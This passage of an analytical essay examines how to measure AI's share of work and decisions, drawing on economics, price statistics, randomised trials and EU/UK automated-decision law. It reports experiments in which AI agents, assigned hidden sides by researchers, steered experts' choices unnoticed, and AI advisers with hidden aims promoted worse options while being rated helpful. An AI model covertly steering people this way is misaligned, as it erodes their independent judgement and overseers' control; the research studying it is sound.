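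Finally, we would expect workflows to use less AI when the steps exposed to it are scattered. Demirer and colleagues found this in the business processes but couldn't detect it in the occupations. They suggest the effect is easier to see where people recorded the order of work than where a model inferred it. This is plausible, but most steps in the business processes matched no labelled task, which weakens that evidence too.

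Demirer and colleagues stress that these are associations, and they don't show whether people have stopped checking the work between AI's steps. The data sometimes showed an automated task followed by a manual one, which the model doesn't allow, so the tests count any use of AI as execution, with or without a check. The labels also pool conversations from many users, so two neighbouring tasks could both count as AI-executed because someone at one company used Claude for the first and someone at another company used it for the second.

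### When tasks depend on one another's quality

Tasks can also depend on one another without forming a chain. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies economist Michael Kremer's O-ring idea, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a product needs every task done well, one badly done task can ruin it, so the qualities of the tasks multiply instead of adding up.

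*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model step by step. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a × h ÷ n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines take over k tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend h ÷ (n − k) hours on each of the others. Output changes as follows:

before: (a × h ÷ n)ⁿ

after: θᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

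In a 40-hour job with five tasks, each task gets eight hours and has a quality of 1. AI takes over three of them at a quality of 0.8. The worker now spends 20 hours on each of the other two, and their quality rises to 2.5. Output, the product of the five qualities, goes from 1 to 0.8³ × 2.5², or 3.2. This assumes that quality rises in proportion to hours, which is probably too generous for most work, but a weaker assumption would still leave some of the gain.

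A task list would put AI's share of this job at 60%. That count is correct, but it doesn't mean that AI accounts for 60% of the output. The output is the quality of all five tasks multiplied together, so halving the quality of any one task would halve the output. There is no natural way to divide such a product between the AI and the worker.

The weights change as well. Using the original hours, AI does 24 of 40 hours of work, or 60%. If the analyst updates the hours for the worker's two tasks to 20 each but keeps the original eight hours for each of AI's three tasks, the share becomes 24 of 64, or 38%. Comparing the two figures, AI would appear to be doing less of the job even though it was doing exactly the same tasks.

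Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up scores task by task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. Firms may also need to adopt several tools together, because automating one task changes what they gain from automating the next. But their model doesn't show that jobs are safe. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points out that a firm saves the whole wage only when it automates the last task a person does, so it has the strongest reason to invest in jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul driving. In a job of 20 tasks, automating the 19th task and automating the 20th each add five percentage points to AI's share, but the person is removed only when the 20th is automated.

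### Work that older lists leave out

Someone who uses an AI agent has to tell it what to do and then review the result. Demirer and colleagues include the time for both in their model of chains, and they treat checking AI's output as a separate kind of labour, "AI management labor". Their model holds the set of steps fixed, so it explains how existing steps regroup but not how new ones arise.

In the insurance claim, the AI system did 85 of the original 100 minutes' work, and the handler did the other 15. Suppose the handler also spends three minutes briefing the system and seven reviewing its work. An older task list doesn't include briefing or reviewing, so AI's share stays at 85%. Counting those ten minutes as the handler's work lowers the share to 77% (85 of 110 minutes). Briefing and reviewing now take up 40% of the handler's time on each claim. They are also the entries an overseer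 most needs, because the old list would still give 85% if the handler stopped reviewing altogether.

New work may end up in a different job from the work it replaced. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while someone in a technical role handles quality assurance and oversees the hospital's models. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could add oversight of the model to the radiologist's job or give it to a specialist. A study that holds occupations fixed would miss work that shifts between jobs in this way. Gans argues that researchers should treat changes in how occupations are classified as part of the effect they are studying.

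Jobs can change even when AI takes over no tasks. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI can lead firms to regroup tasks just by making it easier to pick up someone else's work. For example, good automatic summaries might let one handler take over a claim that a colleague had started. In another version of the paper, Gans models the grouping of tasks alongside wages and finds that a wage study that ignores regrouping can get even the direction of AI's effect wrong.

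### Three remedies from price statistics

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because people change what they buy. A consumer price index (CPI) tracks the cost of a basket of goods. A fixed basket gradually stops resembling what people buy, but when statisticians update it, they have to separate price changes from changes in the basket.

The insurance claim includes these seven steps: the five that the AI system does in a row, the decision to pay, and the release of the money. In year 1 the handler checks each of the five AI steps, and in year 2 only the finished assessment. In year 3 the company also lets the system release payments. Handlers who described their work in year 2 might write a new list with five tasks: brief the system, assess the claim, review the assessment, decide, and release the money. In year 2 the AI does five of the seven steps on the old list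 but only one of the five tasks on the new one.

| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old list | 71% | 71% | 86% |
| Switch lists in year 2 without linking | 71% | 20% | 40% |
| Link the lists using AI's share | 71% | 71% | 143% |
| Link the lists using people's share | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| Recode all records under the new list | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Minimum checks on the five AI steps | 5 | 1 | 1 |

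Keeping the old task list is like keeping a fixed basket of goods in a price index. The figure's meaning stays clear, because it can change only if someone else starts doing the listed work. But the list leaves out new work and keeps counting work that may hardly matter any more. A fixed basket similarly ignores people who switch from steak to chicken when steak becomes more expensive. *“Chain drift” in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Cage, Williams and Church, 2021) cites a commission's 1996 estimate that ignoring such switching between categories led the official US index to overstate inflation by 0.15 percentage points, and ignoring switching within categories by another 0.25.

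A linked series switches to a new task list but uses both lists for a period so that the old and new results can be joined. *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), recommends updating the weights in a consumer price index at least every five years. Statisticians collect prices for the old and new baskets over the same period and use the two results to calculate a linking factor. The insurer would code year 2 under both lists, get 71.4% with the old list and 20% with the new one, and multiply later results from the new list by 71.4 ÷ 20, or 3.57.

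This preserves the movement of the series and brings in new work, but the linked figure is no longer a share of anything. In year 3 it is 143%, which is possible for a price index but not for a share. Linking the people's share instead, from the same records, gives 79% for AI. Because the result depends so much on which share is linked, it would be safer to publish the two series separately, with the overlap year in both.

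The third remedy is to code old records under the new list. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does something similar in a research series that estimates what inflation since 1978 would have been under current methods. BLS reported that from 1978 to 1998, prices rose by an average of 4.28% a year in the research series, compared with 4.73% in the published index. Over 20 years, those rates compound to total increases of about 131% and 152%.

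Recoding applies one definition that fits current work to the whole series, but it can only use what the old records contain. BLS's *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage* says that most of the adjustments extend findings from a short period over a longer one, and that BLS could not estimate some changes for past years. An insurer that didn't log who checked what in year 1 could not recover that information later. Recoding would also require the insurer to keep customers' records for longer, which may conflict with its privacy rules.

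### How false trends show themselves

The fall from 71% to 20% in the insurer's table is an artefact of the new task list. It happens in the year the list changes, and it disappears when the insurer codes a single year's records under both the old and new lists. A real reorganisation can also cause a jump, as in the model of chains, but it would normally show up in the records under an unchanged list too. The loss of four checks in year 2 is an exception, because it is a real change that none of the five methods for calculating AI's share shows.

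When an analyst links too often, a false trend can build up slowly, which statisticians call chain drift. Cage and colleagues repeat an example in which two goods with equal weights alternate between $1 and $2. In each period one price doubles and the other halves. The average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so an index that links these averages shows 25% inflation every period, although prices keep returning to where they started.

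The same thing can happen with AI shares. Suppose AI handles 20% of an office's letters and 40% of its calls in one quarter, and the two shares swap every quarter after that. If the office has equal numbers of letters and calls, AI's overall share is always 30%. But an analyst who links the quarters by averaging the two growth ratios (2 and 0.5, which average 1.25) would report 73% after four quarters (30% × 1.25⁴). Calculating the overall share each quarter and linking those figures would avoid the error.

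The unity test can detect chain drift. The analyst adds the first period's data again at the end of the series, as if everything had returned to its starting point, and multiplies all the links together. Without drift, the product should be 1. For the office's first two quarters, the links are 1.25 forward and 1.25 back, so the product is 1.56. Cage and colleagues used this test and others on US price data from 1999 to 2017. They estimated that drift added only 0.11 percent to measured price change in the index that BLS links every month, but found substantial drift when they linked the same data monthly with a simpler formula.

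A linked series can therefore differ from a fixed one without being wrong. The gap may arise because people have changed what they buy, which one economist calls "good" drift, or because the links don't cancel when they should. The unity test detects the second cause. For AI, a gap between the old list and a linked one could also come from new work, such as reviewing output, so the insurer should check which entries cause it before correcting anything.

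An unusual overlap period causes a different error, because the linking factor carries the distortion into every later figure. If the insurer linked its lists using one holiday month in which the new list gave 16% instead of 20%, while the old list still gave 71%, the factor would be 4.46 instead of 3.57, and every later result would be 25% too high. The IMF prefers a full year as the reference period for indexes that change their base infrequently, partly because seasonal prices can distort a single month. The EU's harmonised index links each year in December, and *Chain linking over December and methodological changes in the HICP* (Dietrich, Eiglsperger and colleagues) examines what happens when a new method gives prices a very different December pattern. An insurer with winter storm claims would need at least a year of overlap for the same reason.

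## Counting decisions instead of tasks

The insurer's task lists won't show who settles a claim, however carefully it links them. It could instead count the points in the work where somebody makes a decision. Anthropic did a version of this for Claude Code, but a model chose what counted as a decision in each session. To repeat the count next year, an insurer needs a definition of a decision that two people would apply in the same way.

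### A test for spotting a decision

A decision is a choice between options that commits a person or organisation and for which someone is answerable. An analyst can go through a workflow and ask of each step:

- Was another option open?
- Did the choice commit someone, so that undoing it would cost money, time or goodwill?
- Who would have to explain the choice if it turned out badly?

Suppose that in the ten-step storm damage claim, the handler decides whether to pay the AI system's estimate but doesn't reconsider the amount. Four steps then pass the test.

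| Decision | Options | What it commits | Who answers for it | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (step 6) | Any figure the damage supports | The sum the company will pay | Head of claims | AI |
| Fraud flag (step 7) | Investigate or let through | Investigators' time and the customer's wait | Head of investigations | AI |
| Payment (step 8) | Pay or refuse | The company's obligation to the customer | Handler | Person |
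| Release (step 10) | Send the money or hold it | Cash that is hard to recover | Handler | Person |

The company has to log every claim, so step 1 involves no choice. Collecting documents, reading the damage report and finding similar claims all involve choices, but those choices commit nobody to anything. Checking the cover usually means applying clear wording, and the letter to the customer reports a decision the handler has already made. Either step could pass the test in a particular case. If it is unclear whether an exclusion for gradual damage applies to an old roof, choosing one reading commits the company, and the claim has a fifth decision.

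The AI system therefore settles two of the four decisions, or 50%, although it accounts for 80% of the steps and 85% of the minutes. If the company later lets it release payments, its share of the decisions rises by 25 points to 75%, while its share of the minutes rises by only five points. Splitting the AI's steps more finely, which inflated its share of the steps, doesn't change its share of the decisions.

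Splitting decisions could still inflate the count. The amount depends on a labour rate, a price for materials and a deduction for wear. Counting these separately gives the AI four decisions out of six, or 67%. A reasonable rule is to count two choices separately only if the company could assign them to different people without either having to revisit the other's work. Separating the labour rate from the price for materials would fail that test at most insurers, though some do divide estimates this way.

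Asking who answers for a decision can also make the AI's share look too small. If nobody at the company would have to explain a missed fraud, the AI's decision about whether to flag it drops out of the count. The analyst should keep such decisions on the list and mark them as having no owner, since an overseer would want to know about them first.

### Splitting a decision into parts

The handler who decides to pay rarely does everything that goes into the decision. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided a decision into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which to adopt), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how those responsible performed). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argued that when the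 people who manage decisions bear little of the financial consequence, someone else needs to control those decisions.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines such as cockpit systems, proposed a different split with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

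Suppose the insurer's system assesses a claim and recommends paying it, the handler approves the recommendation and releases the money, and a manager audits a sample of paid claims each month.

| Work on the payment decision | Who does it | Fama and Jensen | Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect documents, read the report | AI | Part of initiation, if anything | Acquiring information |
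| Compare the claim with the policy | AI | Part of initiation | Analysing information |
| Recommend payment | AI | Initiation | Selecting a decision |
| Approve the recommendation | Person | Ratification | Selecting a decision |
| Release the money | Person | Implementation | Implementing the action |
| Audit paid claims | Person | Monitoring | No stage |

The AI handles one of the four parts in Fama and Jensen's division, and two of the four stages plus some of a third in Parasuraman and colleagues' division. The counts differ because Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to know where to put automation, and so distinguished kinds of information work, while Fama and Jensen wanted to know who keeps whom in check.

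The two schemes also handle a change in the default differently. Suppose the system now pays every claim it recommends unless the handler objects within an hour. On Parasuraman and colleagues' ten-point scale for automation of the choice, this moves the system from level 5, where the machine acts if a person approves, to level 6, where a person has a limited time to veto. Fama and Jensen's scheme has no category for partial approval. Either the handler's silence counts as ratification and the AI has gained only implementation, or it doesn't and the AI has gained ratification as well.

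For an overseer, Fama and Jensen's division is the better starting point, because an AI system bears none of the cost of a wrong payment. A system that proposes and releases payments has all of decision management, which is tolerable if people keep decision control. A system that proposes and approves payments combines management with control, which their theory would keep separate. It is harder to tell whether the two are separate when the insurer uses a second copy of the same model to audit claims, because the auditor is formally separate but may miss all the same errors as the system it checks.

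Neither scheme treats the choice of what to work on separately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides decision-making in AI research into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting covers which questions to investigate and which experiments to run, and authorization is the approval of steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse consequences if wrong. Trumpler and colleagues similarly trace how agents in supply chains take on responsibility for forming tasks, then for breaking down goals, and at the highest levels for interpreting them, while people own the goal throughout. If an insurer's staff set the goal of "fair and prompt settlement" but the system works out what "fair" means, the staff have left much of the decision to the system.

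### Why a poorly informed person approves

How much control a person has when approving a recommendation depends on what they know. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled how one person can have the right to decide (formal authority) while someone else has most of the effective control (real authority).

A principal with the right to decide faces several possible projects, and an agent can make proposals. At least one of the projects is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns how good the projects are with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project they like best. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes its own favourite, and the principal accepts, provided that their interests are close enough to make the proposal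 better than nothing on average. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The chance that the agent's proposal settles the matter is:

agent's real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose the handler has time to form an independent view of 30% of claims, and the system produces sound assessments of 95% of them. The system's real authority over payment is 0.7 × 0.95, or 67%. If the workload grows until the handler can form a view of only 10%, that authority rises to 86%. The handler approves every claim in both cases, so the system's formal authority stays at zero.

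This can happen even if the handler isn't lazy. Suppose the best decision on a claim is worth 100 to the company, an unsettled claim is worth nothing, and the system's proposal, when it has one, is worth 80 on average. Approving proposals on the claims the handler doesn't understand yields an average of 83 across all claims (0.3 × 100 + 0.665 × 80), while leaving those claims unsettled yields 30. Understanding one more claim adds 24 (100 − 0.95 × 80), so the handler will study it only if that takes less than 24 in effort. If the system improves until its proposals are worth 95, the gain falls to about 10, and a sensible handler has less reason to study the claim.

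Part of the theory fits AI badly. In the model, an agent works harder to find good projects when the principal interferes less. That is a reason to give people some freedom, but software doesn't need such encouragement. The principal in the model also knows roughly how far to trust the agent. A company that has just installed a new AI model may not, and then its handlers approve proposals without the knowledge they need to do so sensibly. Pistillo and colleagues draw on Aghion and Tirole to reach the same conclusion about AI companies, that formal human authorization may not guarantee that a human makes the decision.

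Some evidence supports the part about information. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task up and examined the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. The sample is small and expertise was not randomly assigned, but the trade-off is the one the model predicts.

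### Measuring influence

Real authority can be measured by asking how much the outcome changes when the AI's recommendation changes. For a choice between two options, A and B:

influence = share choosing A when the AI recommends A − share choosing A when the AI recommends B

Influence is 0 if the recommendation makes no difference and 1 if people always follow it. A negative value would mean people react against the recommendation.

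The more common measure is the override rate, the share of an AI system's proposals that the responsible person changes or rejects. Companies can calculate it from their records, but it doesn't separate the system's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway. If a claims handler and a system each approve 90% of claims without seeing each other's views, they will agree on at least 80% of them, so the override rate can be low even when the system has no influence on the handler.

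To measure influence, the insurer has to vary the recommendation while keeping the claim the same. It could take 200 closed claims that managers think could reasonably be either paid or refused, then show handlers a recommendation to pay on a random half and to refuse on the rest. If handlers pay 85% of the first group and 30% of the second, the influence is 55 percentage points. The AI is then credited with 0.55 of the payment decision instead of zero, which brings its total to 2.55 out of four decisions, or 64%. That figure applies to unclear claims and would presumably be lower for obvious ones.

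Amounts need a slightly different calculation: the change in what the company pays divided by the change in what the AI proposes. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, uses such a weight to define delegated authority:

final figure = α × AI's figure + (1 − α) × reference figure

The reference comes from a process that the organisation has validated separately. The AI's weight, α, runs from 0 to 1. If the AI proposes $8,000, the reference is $6,000 and α is 0.5, the company pays $7,000. Raising the AI's figure by $1,000 raises the payment by $500, so α is also the AI's influence on the payment. In Dixon's framework, the organisation sets α and adjusts it as evidence about the AI comes in. When people combine the figures, a company can tell them to weight both equally, then vary the AI's figure and find that they gave it a weight of 0.9.

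### An experiment with 50 analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested it in a randomised trial. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse data with Claude Code and advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for its members or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they faced:

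| Choice | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

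KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which both options were defensible for every choice. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each choice, and participants didn't know that it had an assigned side. A hidden prompt also told the agent to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

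The comparison for each choice is between people whose agents leaned one way and people whose agents leaned the other. On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's side 86% of the time. Since a coin chose the side, people who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time, whatever they preferred themselves. The influence was 72 percentage points. The two numbers contain the same information, because with a fair coin and two options:

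influence = 2 × agreement − 1

The 72% is a better measure than the 86% of how much the agent decided. If each person either deferred completely to the agent or ignored it, then 72% deferred and half of the other 28% matched it by chance. Together, these two groups make up the 86% who matched the agent.

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 60% of participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its view switched when it disagreed, 53 points more than the roughly 7% who switched when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. Expertise did help in the hiring test because an expert can detect an invalid solution, but knowing more statistics doesn't tell anyone whether the cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost.

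The result for the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's lean on that decision shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, though, the agent's assigned leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The likely reason is that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each analytical choice could move the estimate by several points, as 新智元 notes. Once the agent had settled how to measure the gain, it had less need to argue about what to recommend.

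Participants' own accounts would have given a different picture. They mostly remembered their choices accurately, but over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents. Researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices, and the estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for a ranking that researchers had assigned it beforehand. It had more influence when it used personal context, but participants' views of its trustworthiness and competence didn't change. Staff saying in a survey that they make their own decisions is therefore weak evidence that they do.

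The trial's cooperative was fictional, so nobody lost money by following poor advice. The researchers told each agent to argue for a side, and an ordinary assistant may push less. Because the trial compares agents arguing for opposite sides, it can't show what people would have chosen with a neutral agent. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. I think an effect of 72 points is large enough to be real despite these limits, but I wouldn't expect exactly the same figure for insurance claims.

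Counting decisions also misses how a model's influence adds up across separate people. Suppose 100 teams would split evenly on how to measure productivity, and all use one model that favours yield per hectare. At the trial's level of influence, about 86 would choose that measure. A reader would see 86 expert teams in agreement, though most of that agreement came from the model. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of such false consensus.

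### When the AI is simply right

One defense of high agreement rates is that people should follow good advice, and the same trial gives this some support. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. Their analyses had serious flaws 55% of the time (about six of 11), compared with 6% for those done with the agent (about three of 50). The numbers are small, and analysts who choose to work alone may differ in other ways. Even so, it would be odd to advise those 11 against accepting help.

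The objection holds for agreement rates taken from ordinary records but not for the 86%, because a coin toss between two defensible methods has no right answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues distinguish deference on such choices from overreliance, which usually means accepting wrong advice and so requires a known right answer.

People can also follow wrong advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for everyday financial or emotional problems before and after consulting an AI adviser. Compared with a neutral adviser, advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on the financial problems and up to 20 on the emotional ones. Most participants still called those advisers helpful.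 The experiment shows that an AI can have a large influence when it is wrong, but it is weak evidence about claims handlers because the participants were not professionals answering for their work.

For decisions with a right answer, the insurer needs to know how often handlers accept right proposals and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose the system is right on 800 claims out of 1,000. One handler accepts 95% of the right proposals and 20% of the wrong ones, or 760 + 40 = 800 in total. Another accepts 80% of both, or 640 + 160 = 800. Both override 20% of proposals, but the second accepts four times as many wrong ones. The insurer can tell the two handlers apart by testing them on proposals with deliberately planted flaws. High influence shows that the AI is deciding the outcome, but doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

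### Decisions as bundles of premises

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some about facts and some about values. In an organisation, many people supply these premises, and the person who signs off on the decision contributes only a few of them. Simon therefore doubted that any one person makes an organisation's decisions.

This is a serious problem for the count of two decisions in four. The handler's decision to pay relies on the amount, the fraud flag and the reading of the policy, all of which come from the AI system, so crediting the whole decision to the handler understates the system's part. The cooperative trial shows how much this can matter, since the agent's leanings on the analytical choices seem to have shaped the recommendation more than its arguments for it did.

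The influence measure can partly accommodate Simon's view, because it doesn't require a single decision-maker. An analyst can vary one premise at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the insurer's records show that handlers pay 96% of claims without a fraud flag and 35% of those with one. The 61-point gap doesn't isolate the flag's influence, because flagged claims are more suspicious anyway. To isolate it, the insurer could take some closed, flagged claims and hide the flag on a random half. If handlers pay 60% of that half, the flag's influence is 25 points (60 − 35).

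But the influences of several premises don't add up to 100%. Suppose a handler refuses only claims that have a flag and an estimate above $10,000. On a flagged claim for $12,000, either removing the flag or cutting the estimate to $9,000 would reverse the decision. Each premise has 100% influence, so the total is 200%. On a flagged claim for $6,000, removing the flag changes nothing. The insurer can report how much each premise matters on a stated set of claims, but it can't divide the decision into percentages for the AI and the handler. I think Simon's objection stands to that extent.

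### Decisions that nobody makes

Henry Mintzberg and two colleagues defined a decision in 1976 as a specific commitment to action, much like the definition used here. Mintzberg later doubted this definition. With James Waters in 1990, and with Ann Langley and others in *Opening up Decision Making* (1995), he argued that researchers had treated decisions as objects that could simply be found. Organisations often act without any identifiable moment of commitment. People may also announce a decision and never act on it, or work through an issue so tied up with others that nobody can tell where one decision ended.

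This criticism mostly doesn't apply to insurance payments, because money leaves an account at a recorded time and a named person releases it. The same is true of a signed contract or a new software permission. A shift in the company's strategy may leave no such record, so counting decisions there would be close to arbitrary.

Authority can pass to an AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. Suppose an update to the fraud model cuts the share of flagged claims from 4% to 2%. The number of investigations halves, though nobody chose that. The AI decided whether to flag each claim before the update and still does, so the count stays at two decisions in four. Similarly, handlers may gradually stop reading assessments without ever deciding to. Counting decisions alone would miss both changes. Repeating the influence test every few months would detect the change in the handlers, and tracking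 the outcomes of each decision would detect the effect of the update.

### Choices inside execution

Any list of decisions also leaves out the small choices an AI system makes while it works. To price a roof, the insurer's system picks comparable claims, chooses a price list and decides how to treat a missing measurement. None of these choices would pass the test for a decision, because nobody answers for them separately, but together they produce the amount for the roof.

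*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) coded 193 separate analysis decisions for two coding agents. A person who made five of those decisions and left the rest to an agent would have made 3% of them, though the five might include everything that mattered. Moving from the default condition to a deliberately biased one changed how often one agent took a particular option on 109 of the decisions, and how often the other did on 68. The two agents' shifts were uncorrelated, and no overall measure of their output differed reliably between conditions, so many of the changes may be noise. Counting all 193 decisions equally would give a precise but nearly meaningless measure of autonomy.

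Weighting the choices by their effect on the outcome is more promising, especially for AI. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an agent's selection of analyses can be replayed, unlike a person's. In its example, an agent can test for an effect in teenagers or in adults, and it looks at the data before choosing which to report. If the two tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, reporting whichever looks better raises that chance to almost 10% (1 − 0.95²). Running the agent again on altered data shows how its choice depends on what it saw, even if nobody listed "choose the age group" as a decision.

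The insurer could have its system price the same claim 100 times. If the estimates range from $7,400 to $8,900, small choices within the estimate can change the price by up to $1,500, and a manager can judge whether someone should make those choices deliberately. But repeated runs reveal only the choices that vary. A system that always uses the cheaper of two price lists would return the same figure every time. A human estimator who independently priced a sample of the same claims could uncover that choice by asking why the system's figures were always lower.

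## What happened when laws counted automated decisions

An insurer that counts decisions for its own use can change its definition whenever the results look wrong. A law has to define an automated decision in advance, and the companies it covers usually have fewer obligations if fewer of their decisions fit the definition. The EU has passed such laws for personal data and content moderation, and New York City has passed one for hiring.

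### A credit score that counted as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes about people. It applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about an individual, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or significantly affects the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The word "solely" seems to make Article 22 easy to avoid, because a company could have an employee confirm every result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret.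 It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the Court relied on a German court's description of lending practice, in which a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The agency therefore had most of the authority in practice, although the banks formally kept it. The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

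Both the agency and the lender must therefore comply with Article 22, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it applies even if nobody objects.

The ruling can greatly change a count of automated decisions. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and an agency gives 200 of the applicants a low score. Bank staff refuse 196 of those 200 and decide the other 800 mainly on income and debts. If the person who signs counts as the decision-maker, none of the 1,000 decisions is automated. Under SCHUFA, the 200 low scores probably count as automated decisions, which makes the share 20%, although the bank works the same way in both cases. An analyst who listed only the bank's own tasks would miss these decisions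 because they happen at the agency.

Counting scores is also difficult. If the agency sends one person's score to five lenders and three of them follow it closely, the same calculation is a decision for those three but only information for the other two. The agency could report one automated decision or three, but its records show only that it sent the score five times. If the lenders also report their refusals, some decisions will appear twice.

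The Court did not define "strongly" as a percentage. Refusing 98% of applicants with low scores would presumably be enough, but it is much less certain that the 65% of flagged claims refused by the insurer's handlers would be. Neither rate separates the influence of the score or the fraud flag from that of other factors.

### Meaningful involvement

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. To comply, a company must be able to reconstruct an individual decision, which it can't do from a yearly percentage of automated decisions.

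The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead defines a solely automated decision as one made with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The Act also relaxes the old prohibition by letting companies make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

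The British test and SCHUFA can classify the same decision differently. If a loan officer studies every file and still refuses 98% of the applicants with low scores, the officer's involvement seems meaningful under the British test, but the bank may still be drawing strongly on the score. The British test is better at identifying perfunctory approval, such as that of the clerk in the repairs office who had three seconds for each letter. But it requires evidence of what the person read and changed, and the company usually makes the first judgement about whether the person's involvement was meaningful.

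### A record for every restriction

Each time an online platform removes or restricts a user's content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires two fields about automation in every record. One indicates whether software detected the content, and the other whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

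The front page of the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database has shown 3.8 billion records from 367 active platforms over six months, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. That percentage reflects a few marketplaces more than social media. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found that Google Shopping sent 67.8% of the 1.49 billion records from the database's first 100 days. A company with that share could change the overall automated percentage by up to 68 percentage points by filling in one field differently.

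The database also leaves out decisions not to act. Suppose a platform receives complaints about 1,000 posts. Software clears 980 of them and removes five, and people remove the other 15. The database would receive 20 records, 25% of them fully automated, although software decided 98.5% of the cases.

Account suspensions also make it unclear what counts as one decision. When a moderator suspends an account and software then deletes its 99 posts, the platform reports no automated decisions if it files one record for the whole event, and 99% if it files one for each of the 100 actions. Trujillo and colleagues found that the original form didn't let platforms name an account as the target of a restriction, so several companies entered "other" and described the account in free text.

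### Eight platforms and their labels

The table shows how eight social media platforms filled in the automation fields during those 100 days, and what they stated in their own transparency reports. The periods covered by the reports only partly overlap with the period covered by the database.

| Platform | Most common entry in the database | Share of its records | The company's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
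| TikTok | Fully automated detection and decision | 92% | 45% of non-advertising removals were automatic |
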